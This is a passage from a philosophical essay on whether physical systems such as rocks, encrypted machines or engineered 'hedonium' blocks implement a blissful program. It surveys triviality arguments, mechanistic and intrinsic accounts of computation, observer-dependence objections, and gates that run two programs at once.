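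The stone fails the third condition. If we know its temperature is T+3, we know the program has reached A for the second time, which we couldn't learn from the letter A alone. Unlike the counterfactual condition, this one also seems to exclude the wristwatch and the notebook. The tick number shows which cycle the program is on, and a page of the notebook contains the whole history of inputs. In an ordinary digital circuit, each component pushes its output back towards a standard voltage, so the exact voltage reveals very little about earlier steps.

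One might object that a real circuit warms up as it runs, so its complete physical state would also reveal how long it had been running. Anderson and Piccinini can reply that the mapping uses only the voltages. This reply doesn't work for the stone, because if we ignore everything that distinguishes T from T+3, we have no temperature left to use. Of all the limits on mappings, this one gives the clearest physical reason for excluding the stone. But Anderson and Piccinini don't claim that meeting it is enough for bliss. They think consciousness most likely involves physical qualities as well as computation, in which case a block could run the right program perfectly and feel nothing.

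### Bliss under encryption

Encryption is a hard test for all of these limits. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The owner of a secret key encrypts each bit as a long, random-looking string of digits, and the computer transforms these strings by rules that correspond to logical operations on the original bits. Only someone with the key can decrypt the result. Suppose a civilisation runs its blissful program this way, perhaps to stop rivals from tampering with it.

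The encrypted machine meets the counterfactual condition, because if a hidden bit had been different, later bits would have changed as the program requires. It can also have separate parts, since each encrypted bit can occupy its own region of memory. But nobody knows a practical way to find the mapping without the key. We should still judge the mapping's simplicity by the shortest rule that exists for it, which can include the key. If a mapping counted as simple only when an observer could find it, destroying the last copy of the key would end the bliss without touching the machine, which is hard to believe.

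On that measure, the encrypted program does well if it is large. Decrypting the billionth step takes no more work than decrypting the first, so the mapping isn't running the program. A small program does worse because the key can be much longer than the program itself. A 1,000-bit key would be more than sixty times as long as the toy machine's table, which has eight two-bit entries, or 16 bits.

If the key could be as long as the whole run, the rock would again count as running the program. In a one-time pad, the key is a string of bits as long as the message, and for any two messages of the same length, some key turns one into the other. Manheim describes the sandstorm's mapping in almost the same way: we add the sand's bits to the mind's bits and use the sums to get from one to the other. A short key used for the whole program is different because it has to work at every step.

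Requiring natural groupings leads to the opposite conclusion, that the machine isn't running the program. The many strings that stand for 0 have nothing obvious in common except that the key decrypts them all to 0, so this is about as unnatural as a realisation can be. Yet the owner gets the right answers, which strongly suggests that the machine is running the program. On the robust mapping account, the answer seems to depend on a technical detail. If each string still carries traces of the steps that produced it, it contains too much information, like a page of the notebook, and the machine doesn't qualify. If the machine keeps refreshing the strings with new random digits, those traces disappear and it might qualify. It would be surprising if whether the machine felt bliss depended on those random digits.

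### What a mechanism is for

Piccinini's mechanistic account (2015) starts from a system's function. A functional mechanism is an organised set of components that each have a function, like the parts of the digestive system. It computes if it has the function of processing "vehicles" (physical variables or their values) according to a rule. The rule must be medium-independent, which means it is sensitive only to certain differences between parts of the vehicles and not to their other physical properties.

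The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this excludes most things. A rock fails because its parts have no functions. A corkscrew has a function, but Piccinini counts that function as dependent on its medium. A device meant to process voltages would still fail if it didn't follow a suitable rule in processing them. The toy circuit passes, and so would a version made of water pipes, because the table requires only two distinguishable levels in each of two places.

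The mechanistic account also allows for mistakes. Suppose a component breaks and the circuit goes from A to D on input 1. On a purely causal account, the circuit now runs a different table without error, while on the mechanistic account it runs the toy program badly. Engineers talk about faults in the second way, but it exposes a problem for hedonium. If a fault made a blissful processor go through the misery program, we could say that it had miscomputed, but that wouldn't make it any less miserable, because its feelings presumably depend on the program it actually runs rather than the one its function requires.

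Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, poses a dilemma about how to establish that a rule is medium-independent. We might infer it from what a system responds to. Neurons would then qualify, since whether they fire depends on voltage. But so would a cylinder lock, which has the function of responding to the heights along a key, whatever the key's metal, colour or temperature. Maley adds lawn sprinklers, lifts and torque wrenches. Alternatively, we might start with an abstract rule and build something to follow it, as we do with computers. But brains don't come with a definition of the rule they are meant to follow, so on this approach they would never count as computing.

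The lock is less of a threat to hedonium than to Piccinini's account. Piccinini wants to distinguish computers from everything else, but a builder only needs to know whether a block runs one particular program. Even if a lock computes, it runs nothing more complicated than a lock's program. The other half of the dilemma, that brains may not compute, is more serious. A hedonium processor would come with a definition, so it could qualify as a computer when a brain could not. But our evidence that any process feels good comes from creatures with brains. If brains don't compute, we have no example of a program that feels like anything.

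### A block that nobody built

A block of hedonium could get its function from its builder's intention, its history or its present organisation. We can compare these by imagining that dust drifting between the stars happens to settle into an atom-for-atom copy of a working block. Such a copy is extremely unlikely to form, but it would respond to anything we did to it in the same way as the original.

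If function comes from the builder's intention, the chance block has no function, so on the mechanistic account it computes nothing. A functionalist who thinks that bliss depends on computing in this sense has to deny that the block is blissful. The builder's block is a problem too, because the same hardware would have had a different function if the engineer had wanted a heater and copied the design by mistake. People's feelings don't seem to depend on what their parents intended, and it is hard to see why a processor's feelings should depend on what its engineer intended.

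Using a system's history to decide which program it runs works little better. Hearts have the function of pumping blood partly because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive. A block made by probes might inherit a function from the blocks before it, but the first block would have no such ancestors, and neither would the lump of dust. If history matters, the first block might feel nothing while an identical successor was ecstatic. Anyone who found Maudlin's argument troubling should find this worse, because his intact and damaged machines at least differed in an idle part, while these two blocks are identical.

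Present organisation gives both blocks the same function, which seems right, but it is harder to say what that function is. Maley distinguishes a thin sense of function, in which a part merely plays some causal role, from a purpose. The pigments that make an eye green play a causal role, but having green eyes serves no purpose. Many ordinary objects have functions in the thin sense, so requiring only that wouldn't exclude much. If we require a purpose, we might say that a part has one if it helps keep the whole system going. The pumps that cool the block would then have a purpose, but the blissful circuit might not, since a sealed block would last just as long without it.

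Some philosophers drop purposes and let our explanatory perspective help settle what computes. In *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo argues that such views either collapse into existing ones or give an implausible account of physical computation. Critics who say that mechanisms also depend on observers would say the same of purposes. But even if purposes are objective, the chance block suggests that they are the wrong kind of fact to settle which program runs. Anderson and Piccinini's conditions give the same result for both blocks without mentioning purposes, which is a considerable advantage for a theory of experience.

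### What each limit costs

Sprevak examined the triviality arguments of Hinckfuss, Searle, Putnam and Chalmers and concluded that, together, they refute the view that a matching structure is enough for implementation. More sophisticated theories can avoid the problem, but they have drawbacks. If we limit complexity, whether a system runs a program may depend on an arbitrary threshold. If we insist on natural groupings, we may exclude encrypted programs, and if we require a function, we exclude the block made of dust. Sprevak tentatively proposes reducing these drawbacks through pluralism, which means accepting more than one account of implementation.

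We might also stop trying to define physical realisation. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats it as a primitive concept, arguing that attempts to define concepts such as cause, person and knowledge in simpler terms have also failed. We can still say a good deal about a concept without defining it. On this view, there could be a fact about which program a block runs, but a builder couldn't use the view to work out which designs to avoid.

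Pluralism about what "runs the program" means works well for scientists. Someone repairing a computer can ask what its parts are for, while someone studying a neural network can look for a translation that predicts its behaviour. A computational functionalist needs a single meaning, at least where experience is concerned. If the encrypted block runs the blissful program in one sense but not in another, we still need to know which sense determines whether bliss occurs, and neither the repairer nor the researcher has any reason to find out.

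A cautious builder could avoid some of these disputes by building ordinary processors for the purpose, with separate parts, standard voltages and no encryption. Such a machine would have a short mapping, natural groupings and a function, and it would probably satisfy Anderson and Piccinini's account. But it would need more matter and energy than a machine stripped down to the minimum that the builder's favoured account requires.

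## Does computation exist only for an observer?

Very few programs would fit the cautious builder's processor, but Searle would still deny that the processor itself runs any of them. Putnam's theorem is about how many programs fit a physical system, and Chalmers's conditions reduce that number enormously. Searle objects that a program fits a machine only in relation to someone who treats the machine's states as symbols, which could be true even if exactly one program fitted each machine.

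### Syntax and physics

In his 1990 lecture and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle contrasted features that things have in themselves with features that depend on observers and users. The wood in a chair would have the same mass if people had never existed, but it wouldn't be a chair. Searle thought that being a computer was like being a chair. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. To compute is to manipulate symbols, such as 0s and 1s, by rules that concern only their form, or syntax.
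2. Physics does not define what a symbol is, or when two things are the same symbol. A 0 might be a low voltage in one machine and an empty water trough in another.
3. So we don't discover syntax in a physical system. We assign it.

Pleasure and pain don't seem to depend on an observer in this way, since a toothache hurts no matter how anyone else classifies it. Suppose engineers fill a galaxy with blissful processors and then die out, leaving nobody to interpret them. The voltages would keep changing as before, but on Searle's view nothing there would be computing. If the bliss continued, computation can't have produced it.

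The second step is weaker than it looks. Within one circuit, the components respond the same way to every voltage in the low range, even though no physical property unites the 0s in every possible machine. Unlike a banknote, which buys things only while people accept it, a logic gate keeps switching whatever people think. Searle could reply that the switching is ordinary physics, with no symbols in it. A functionalist might accept that, provided the pattern of switching is real and pleasure depends on the pattern. To rule out this position, a critic has to show that the pattern needs an observer too.

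### Lerchner's mapmaker

The most detailed recent attempt comes from Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*. Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from the usual definition of implementation as a mapping from physical states to abstract ones, and asks where each item in it comes from:

1. The physical states are continuous quantities, such as voltages, and mean nothing in themselves.
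2. The abstract states are concepts. An agent forms the concept of red by having many experiences of red and extracting what they share. An algorithm that clusters similar data finds a statistical average, but without the experience it has no concept.
3. The mapping exists in the mind of an agent who assigns physical states to a finite set of symbols. Lerchner calls this agent the mapmaker and the assignment "alphabetization".
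4. Computation therefore requires a mapmaker who is already conscious, so it can't be what makes anything conscious in the first place.

Lerchner accepts that some physical systems settle into stable states without help, as a transistor does when it holds at 5 volts. He calls this discretization and thinks it falls short of alphabetization, because nothing in the transistor makes 5 volts a "1". When a voltage rises from 2.0 to 2.1, the physical state changes but the computation doesn't. He concludes from this that the computation depends on the mapmaker's rules and not on the physics.

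Lerchner illustrates the point with a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages, which can be read as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock prices, depending on the key used. For example, 3, 3, 3 and 1 volts could be the symphony's first four notes, three Gs and an E flat, or a share price that holds steady and then falls. He adds that the sequence could equally be the melody played backwards, and that no physical fact about the voltages favours any of these readings.

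This leads Lerchner to separate simulation from instantiation. Simulating a process means manipulating physical tokens so that they track the relations between our concepts of it, while instantiating it means reproducing its physical dynamics. A graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without making any glucose. An artificial heart pumps blood but doesn't release the hormones a living heart releases. Similarly, he argues, a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts, and it would switch the same way if its symbols referred to nothing.

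Lerchner rejects the idea that consciousness emerges from complex computation as wetness emerges from water molecules. Wetness depends on what the molecules physically do, he argues, whereas making a description more complex doesn't turn it into the thing described. He grants that cameras and limbs would connect a robot's symbols to the world, but denies that they would give the symbols real meaning. A weather model with live sensors is still not the weather, he says, and somebody had to calibrate the converter that turns a temperature into an integer. He argues that analogue chips need an interpreter too, just as an analogue clock tells the time only if someone maps the angles of its hands to hours.

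Lerchner still allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution. On this view, hedonium could exist as a special material, but running a blissful program on ordinary chips would only simulate it.

### What the circuit does without being told

The rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a poor example for Lerchner's purpose. If the difference doesn't affect the computation, that is because the next transistor responds the same way to both voltages, whether or not anyone is watching. The mapmaker supplies the name "1", but under computational functionalism, bliss doesn't depend on that name.

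The melody has a similar weakness. The notes and the share prices form the same pattern under different names, so someone who ties experience to patterns doesn't have to choose between them. The backwards melody is a different pattern, but no fixed key produces it. Backwards, the four notes are E flat, G, G, G, so 3 volts would have to mean E flat at the first step and G at the next two. We would have to distinguish the voltages by when they occurred, as Putnam did with his rock.

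Lerchner's fourth step also confuses the concept of computation with computation itself. Volcanoes existed before there were minds to classify them as volcanoes. And if pain can't cause anything in a circuit because a gate's switching already has a physical cause, the same seems true of pain in a brain, where a neuron fires because charged particles cross its membrane. Lerchner would say that experience in the brain is made of the physical activity, so it plays a part in what that activity causes, but a functionalist can say the same about a circuit.

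A critic on the forum LessWrong replied in *computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* that the mapmaker must be part of the brain. If mapmaking is something a brain physically does, other hardware might be able to do it too. The critic quotes Alex Bogdan, who thinks Lerchner treats having genuine concepts as already requiring consciousness, which "risks deciding the issue by definition". Lerchner could insist that a computer would only simulate mapmaking, but that assumes the distinction he set out to establish, and the example of photosynthesis doesn't establish it for minds. Simulating glucose doesn't produce the substance, but a simulated calculator really does add, and we don't yet know whether pleasure is more like glucose or addition.

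### Which choices does a mechanism leave open?

Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against the reply that computation belongs to mechanisms, as Piccinini holds. They point out that a program can run on physically different machines, so it can't be identical to any one of them and must be an abstract type that they share. Requiring a certain kind of mechanism means fewer machines belong to the type, but on their view someone still has to decide which ones do.

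This proves too much. A coin, a planet's orbit seen from above and a ripple in a pond can all be roughly round, and roundness is an abstract type, but they don't need anyone to sort them into it. Bishop and Nasuto are on firmer ground when they name the particular choices that a mechanism leaves open. Their simplest example is a logic gate with two inputs:

| First input | Second input | Output |
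|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V |

Suppose a logic gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND, because its output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes OR, because its output is true when at least one input is. This example, from earlier work by Spencer and colleagues, is a problem for several attempts to explain computation without an observer. Kaplan and Craver require a computational model to correspond to the parts and activities of the real mechanism, but both descriptions of the gate meet that requirement. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski appeals to natural selection, which gives a mechanism its role without an engineer. Bishop and Nasuto reply that selection favours a mechanism for what it does for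 the organism, and a gate would do the same thing whether we called it AND or OR.

They admit that fewer descriptions fit as a system becomes more complex, though they think the choice of what counts as "true" always remains. That seems right. But the table of voltages is the same on either reading, so someone who thinks that experience depends on computation can say it depends only on what the two readings have in common. In that case, nothing about a feeling can depend on whether a gate is "really" an AND or an OR.

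Bishop and Nasuto would reject that fallback, because they think feeling requires a self-maintaining system with a stake in its own survival. Nasuto and colleagues built a mobile robot controlled by a culture of living rat neurons on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back commands, but the robot showed no sign of agency. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue isn't enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. If so, even a vat of nerve cells might not be hedonium. But the experiment is weak evidence about feeling, since a culture of neurons could feel something faint without showing any agency we would recognise.

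### Interpretation and implementation

Ma and Kanai give the fullest reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026). They grant that labels depend on observers but deny that this matters. They distinguish interpretation, such as calling a voltage "1" or a neuron's response "red", from implementation, such as whether the voltage opens a gate, drives another transistor or stores a value, which doesn't depend on the label. They argue that if consciousness is computational at all, it must depend on implementation. They accept that anyone who reserves "computation" for symbols that someone interprets can treat theirs as a different view.

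They propose two criteria, both necessary and neither sufficient for consciousness, even together:

- **C1, system-intrinsic instantiation.** The relevant property must stay the same when we rename the system's variables and leave its dynamics alone. A triangle keeps its angles when we rotate the axes of the graph. Which side of a coin wins a bet depends on what the gamblers agreed.
- **C2, causal-dynamical organisation under intervention.** The system's variables must constrain one another, and this organisation must show up in how the system responds when we interfere with it.

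A system can meet one half of C2 without the other. A strip made of two metals bends when we heat it, whatever we call the bending, so it satisfies C1 and meets the half of C2 that requires a reliable response to interference. But in a simple description its state is a single quantity, with no other variable to constrain, so it fails the other half.

Lerchner had argued that even picking out a "hidden state" already puts a label on it. Ma and Kanai answer by separating three kinds of choice, which they call tiers:

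| Tier | A choice about the toy circuit | Can the choice be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| (i) Labels | Whether to call "both wires low" A or P | No, it only changes the name |
| (ii) Partition | Where the circuit ends, which quantities describe it and which interventions to consider | Yes, if interventions don't have the effects it predicts |
| (iii) Grain | Whether to describe the circuit with four states or two | Yes, because the circuit's dynamics settle it once we fix a partition and a measure |

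The objections from Searle, Putnam and Lerchner succeed against anyone who locates consciousness in the labels. To go further, a critic would have to show that choosing a partition or a grain is also just labelling. Ma and Kanai think it isn't, because changing the partition can change our predictions about what will happen when we interfere with a system, and changing the labels can't.

Ma and Kanai test the criteria on four cases. A Hopfield network stores several patterns as stable states of a set of interconnected units. If we disturb a unit slightly, the network returns to the same pattern, but a larger disturbance can send it to another. Renaming the units doesn't change the stored patterns, so the network satisfies C1, and it satisfies C2 because the units correct one another. They don't think it is conscious, partly because it has no model of itself. A lookup table that reproduces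 the network's outputs fails C2, because changing one of its entries doesn't reveal any of the network's stable patterns or error correction.

The third case is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots. Its internal activity during one step is transient, and later steps receive mostly stored text. Ma and Kanai conclude that a standard transformer fails the first half of C2 from one session to the next, however complex each step is. This conclusion depends heavily on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system includes the memory that holds the text, its state does persist and affects everything that comes later. A block of hedonium that kept its state in its own registers and fed it back at every step would avoid the problem.

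The last case is the architecture proposed in Beautiful Loop, a theory that ties consciousness to a unified model of the world whose beliefs the system shares recursively among its parts. Ma and Kanai leave this case undecided. The beliefs seem to be organised as C2 requires, but C1 holds only if the system's own dynamics pick out those beliefs, and a modeller might instead have chosen them for convenience.

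The view is most vulnerable at the second tier, where Ma and Kanai concede that the evidence doesn't single out one partition. Two partitions might both correctly predict the effects of every intervention and still lead to different answers about consciousness. A scientist can use whichever is more convenient, but someone who wants to know whether a block is blissful can't choose between them on that basis.

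### A simulation that keeps its insides

A follow-up paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026), applies the view to Lerchner's distinction. In Kanai and Ma's terms, a system intrinsically realises a program only if each group of physical states that stands for one program state makes a real difference to how the system behaves. An observer might find a code under which a system's states follow a program for every input, even though the system doesn't respond to the groups the code picks out. The encrypted block seems to be like this, since nothing in the machine treats all the strings that stand for 0 alike.

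Kanai and Ma's earlier method for finding a system's own states, which they call Canonical Functionalism, was purely behavioural. Two internal states *x* and *y* counted as the same if, for every possible sequence of future inputs *w*, the system would give the same outputs whether it started in *x* or in *y*. They now think this leaves out too much, because it makes a lookup table equivalent to the system it copies. The method does even worse with hedonium. If a sealed block has no outputs, all its states count as the same one, so the method finds no blissful program in it.

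They repair the method by including interventions and measurements inside the system as well as at its boundary. Their main result is that if consciousness depends on this richer structure, any system with the structure has the corresponding consciousness, even if people call the system a simulation. Anyone who denies that a simulated brain feels must therefore say what it lacks. Lerchner can answer "metabolism" or "the right physics", but he would then be relying on a theory of consciousness, which he had hoped to avoid.

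### Choosing a level of description

Ma and Kanai still need a way to choose the grain that doesn't depend on anyone's interests, and they borrow two candidates. One is effective information, a measure that the neuroscientist Erik Hoel has used to compare descriptions of the same system. We set the system to each of its *n* states equally often and record the distribution of next states, *p*ᵢ, that follows from each. If *p̄* is the average of these distributions and D measures in bits how far one distribution differs from another, then:

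EI = (1/*n*) × the sum of D(*p*ᵢ ‖ *p̄*) over all *n* states

With the toy machine's input held at 1, we can compare two descriptions of it. The first uses all four states. The second merges A, B and C into "looping" and calls D "stuck". Suppose we then damage the machine so that from A, B or C it jumps at random to one of those three, while D still leads only to D.

| | Four states | Two states |
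|---|---|---|
| Working machine | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Damaged machine | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

If we set the damaged machine's state to A, B or C, we learn only that D won't come next, which is about 0.42 bits of information. Setting it to D gives 2 bits, and the average over the four states is 0.81. The measure is therefore higher for the four-state description while the machine works and for the two-state description once it breaks. Nobody's interests affect the calculation, but someone chose the four starting states and decided to set each equally often. We would also need a reason to think that feelings occur at the most informative grain, which is convenient for scientists but might not be special in any other way.

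Integrated information theory provides such a reason because it was designed as a theory of consciousness. It measures how far a set of physical parts, as a whole, constrains its own past and future beyond what the parts do separately. We can roughly test for this by cutting connections. In the toy circuit on input 1, each wire's next voltage depends on the other wire. If we replace the influence in either direction with random noise, we can no longer predict what the circuit will do next. In the recording, two separate players drive the wires, so the same cut makes no difference and the pair has no integration.

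The theory then applies its exclusion postulate, under which only the candidate with the most integrated structure is conscious, among overlapping candidates at every grain. A system's boundary and grain would then be physical facts, leaving an observer very little to choose.

On this theory, a program matters only through its effects on the hardware. Kanai and Ma report a result by Findlay and colleagues (2024), who compared a small system of logic gates with a simple stored-program computer that simulated it. The two were fully functionally equivalent, but according to the theory they did not have the same experience. A builder who accepted the theory couldn't turn a warehouse of ordinary servers into hedonium by installing software on them. They would have to wire the physical components so that they constrained one another in the right way, and every extra copy would need new hardware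 of the same kind.

Ma and Kanai share the theory's emphasis on what a system does to itself, but they don't adopt its mathematics. They acknowledge that different measures can select different grains in one system, so someone has to choose a measure. Ma and Kanai think we can make this choice scientifically, by comparing theories of consciousness with evidence from brains. That evidence comes mostly from creatures that can report what they feel, so it may be of little use for judging a sealed block.

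### Living with the observer

Other philosophers accept that computation depends on how we describe things, but try to limit what follows from this. Paul Schweizer, in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, lets any mapping count, so a stone can run whatever program a brain runs. He argues that this refutes computational theories of mind only if running the program is sufficient for having the mind, and he rejects that assumption. A theory of cognition can then restrict what counts as cognition without restricting what counts as implementing a program. This position is consistent, but it gives up the claim that running the right program is enough to produce bliss, which was the reason to think hedonium could be made by writing software. If every stone already runs the blissful program, something other than the program must distinguish a happy brain from a stone.

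*Computation in Context* (2024) also allows that every system implements every computation, but holds that we always say what a system computes relative to some way of regarding it. Such claims can still be false. A passenger on a train is moving relative to the track, but it is false that the passenger is moving relative to the seat. Likewise, once we settle that low voltages are 0s, it is false that the toy circuit goes from A to D on input 1. Engineers need nothing more, but a patient's pain doesn't depend on how the doctor regards the patient, so a computational functionalist would have to explain why one way of regarding a brain is the one that counts.

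Tomasik, who denies that consciousness is a deep fact, doesn't think there is anything to explain. He compares asking whether a physical system is a mind with asking whether an object is a table. A flat rock that hikers eat from is a table for some purposes and not for others, and once we know its shape and what people do with it, there is no further fact to discover. He thinks the same is true of minds, and that what we count as a mind depends partly on what we care about. The comparison fits some hard cases well, such as an insect or a half-finished simulation, but it is much harder to accept for one's own toothache, which seems to hurt no matter how anyone uses the word "mind".

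### A bag of popcorn

The consciousness researcher Michael Johnson used the example of a bag of popcorn to argue against the functionalist approach to suffering that Tomasik favours. If you shake the bag, the moving kernels have simulated someone being tortured under some interpretations but not under others. Johnson thought a functionalist could not clearly answer whether you had tortured anyone. He concluded that an ethics concerned with suffering should tie suffering to physics, because there is no objective way to tell from a system's physics which computations it performs.

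The popcorn itself is easy to dismiss. The kernels wouldn't have followed the torture program if the bag had started in a slightly different state, so they fail Chalmers's test and C2. Johnson's question is more difficult when we ask it about a processor that passes both. A builder who has just switched on a block of hedonium wants to know whether anyone is happy, and the answer depends on which of these views is correct:

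| If this is right | The builder could aim at |
|---|---|
| Programs exist only for observers, and feeling depends on physical constitution | A material with the right physical dynamics, whatever program anyone reads into it |
| Feeling requires metabolism | Something that maintains itself and can fail to |
| Feeling depends on a system's own causal organisation | A particular causal structure, at a grain that a theory of consciousness has to supply |
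| Integrated information theory | Components that physically constrain one another, with no reliance on software |
| Any mapping counts, but no program is sufficient for feeling | Whatever else a happy brain has that a stone lacks |
| What a system computes is relative to a way of regarding it | The blissful program under a stated scheme, if that scheme has any bearing on feeling |
| There is no deep fact about which systems feel | Whatever the builder, on reflection, wants to count as bliss |

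On most of these views, a builder could be wrong about whether the block is blissful, and might find out by learning more about brains. A builder who accepted Tomasik's view, in the last row, could still investigate what the block does, but would then have to decide whether to call it happy. If a galaxy failed to count as blissful by one standard, the builder could make it count by changing the standard.

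## Could the same circuit count as both joy and misery?

Suppose the builder disagrees with Tomasik and thinks there is a fact about whether the block is happy. Suppose too that the builder's account of implementation excludes rocks, walls and wristwatches. A weaker form of Putnam's problem remains, because one well-made device can count as running several programs at once under that account. If one of those programs is blissful and another miserable, then either something determines which feeling the block has, or it feels both bliss and misery.

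### One gate, several functions

The simplest example is Bishop and Nasuto's logic gate, which computes AND if high voltage means 1 and OR if low voltage means 1. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave a similar example around 1950. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021), Fresco, Copeland and Wolf conclude that a physical system's dynamics don't determine which function it computes, except in special cases.

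We can make the same switch throughout a computer. Each AND becomes an OR, each OR becomes an AND, and an inverter, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, stays an inverter. The machine follows this mirror-image program as reliably as the original. But both programs group the voltages the same way, so a functionalist can say they are one program under two sets of names.

Shagrir blocks that reply by changing the groups themselves. He describes a gate, P, that distinguishes low (below 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10) voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

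| Inputs to P | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle also counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

P computes AND if only high voltage counts as 1, and OR if middle voltage also counts as 1. Both interpretations use unbroken ranges of voltage and hold for every possible input, so P passes Chalmers's test under each.

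We have to use the same grouping for every gate in a machine, so if every gate were a P, changing the grouping would only swap all the ANDs for ORs. Shagrir adds another gate, S, that computes AND on either grouping. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. A chain of gates in the order S, P, S, P then computes four ANDs on one grouping, and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. He concludes that an engineer could use such gates to build a machine that runs two different complex automata at once, each with the same number of gates and the same amount of memory. He offers no mathematical proof, and he doesn't claim that ordinary machines do this.

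The trick is more limited than Shagrir suggests, as another of his examples shows. He says that a gate he calls Q computes XOR (1 when exactly one input is 1) on the first grouping and NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) on the second. Suppose its inputs are 3 volts and 7 volts. On the first grouping, only high counts as 1, so the inputs are 0 and 1, and XOR requires an output above 5 volts. On the second, middle also counts as 1, so both inputs are 1, and NAND requires an output below 2.5 volts. No gate can do both. An inverter can't work on both groupings either. A 3-volt input is a 0 on the first grouping, so the output must be above 5 volts, but on the second grouping that input and output are both 1. Complex programs need to invert things. Even the toy circuit does, because on input 1 its second wire goes high when both wires are low, and low when only the first is high.

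With four levels, the construction works. Suppose each wire can be at 0, 1, 2 or 3 volts:

| Voltage | Bit in one program | Bit in the other program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

An engineer can now design each gate to do one job on the left-hand bits and an unrelated job on the right-hand bits. However, the right-hand program counts both 1 and 3 volts as 1, and 2 volts as 0. Shagrir had wanted to avoid joining separate ranges like this, but flash memory chips do it too, so it would be hard to reject the machine for that alone. A block like this could run the blissful program on one set of bits and the misery program on the other.

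### Two minds on the same wires

Shagrir thinks cases like this count against the idea that running the right program is enough to have a mind. A machine might even run the same mind twice, in different states. With 3 volts on both inputs, for example, S turns two 0s into a 0 under one grouping and two 1s into a 1 under the other. One copy might see a ball as red while the other sees it as blue. Neither copy would have contradictory experiences or need to be aware of the other.

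Chalmers had already accepted that one piece of matter could have two minds, as a powerful computer might if it ran two AI programs. This seems right for the four-level block too. Raising a wire from 0 volts to 1 changes the misery program's bit but not the blissful program's, so these are two processes that share some wires. The block would contain both joy and misery, which is a well-defined outcome, though not one the builder would want.

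Shagrir objects that the extra mind would be deluded about its surroundings and would have no effect on anything. These are problems for a theory of human minds, but they matter less for a sealed block, where even the intended program has no surroundings to represent accurately.

We could try to rule out the extra mind by counting only the most detailed program a device runs, given some standard way of grouping its physical states. Scheutz's later work defines that program. For P, it is the gate with three values, which is neither AND nor OR. Shagrir calls this move ad hoc, because under it a person would no longer count as having a mind if a few of their neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two.

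### Can the surroundings choose?

Another proposal, externalism about computation, is that a device runs whichever program its surroundings respond to. If we connect P to a motor that moves an arm whenever the output is above 2.5 volts, P seems to compute OR. Shagrir replies that another arm might move slowly at middle voltages and quickly at high ones. We can count slow movement as movement or not, so the arm's response doesn't settle which program P runs.

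The philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker turn this into a general argument in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (2022). They start from a modest version of Putnam's result, which holds that some systems run more than one computation during a single physical process, even under stricter accounts of implementation. They call this the multiple-computations theorem and derive it from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that relates a system's exact state to its large-scale properties.

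The exact state of a gas includes the position and speed of every molecule. Its pressure and energy distribution are two of infinitely many partial descriptions of that state, all true at once. We notice only the ones that our senses and instruments respond to, some of which follow useful regularities such as the gas laws. On this analysis, a computation is the way the exact state changes over time plus a choice of which partial descriptions to call 0 and 1. Physics determines how the state changes, but nothing in physics favors one choice of partial descriptions over another.

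Hemmo and Shenker then ask whether a measuring device, or anything else nearby, could single out one description. The device has many features of its own, and each may respond to different features of the computer. Its electrical state might depend on one feature of the computer while the gravitational pull on it depends on another. To say which of these links matters, we have to prefer one feature of the device, and nothing in the device or the computer determines which one to prefer. Adding another device to settle this raises the same question about that device.

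An externalist could stop the regress by insisting that behaviour, such as muscle contraction, is what counts. Hemmo and Shenker reply, as Putnam did, that this collapses into behaviourism. Appealing to behaviour helps even less with hedonium, because a sealed block exchanges only power and heat with its surroundings, and a cooling system that responds to the total heat doesn't determine whether 3 volts is a 0 or a 1.

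They think the regress stops only if a mental state is identical to some physical feature of the brain, regardless of the brain's surroundings. This is the type-identity theory that Putnam rejected in the 1960s. On their version, physically different kinds of things can't have the same kind of experience. Hedonium would need whatever physical feature happy brains have, and we wouldn't need to describe the block as running a program.

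Part of their case is that each of us seems to have a single mind, though the brain runs many computations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a second mind shared someone's brain but couldn't control what they said, neither they nor their doctors would be likely to find out. Someone who can accept unnoticed minds, as Chalmers can, doesn't need the surroundings to determine which computation counts.

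### Which numbers are negative?

Accepting that there are minds we haven't noticed doesn't settle whether a single process is pleasure or pain if we can read it as either. A program might use a number to represent how well things are going, and we would need to know which numbers are good.

Behaviour can provide a clue. Tomasik, on Reducing Suffering, imagines a machine that learns from rewards. It performs some action three times and receives 0011, 0110 and 0111. It performs the action three more times, receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and avoids the action from then on. Programmers commonly read such strings either as unsigned numbers, which are never negative, or as signed numbers. In the usual signed scheme, a string that begins with 1 is negative, and its value is its unsigned value minus 16.

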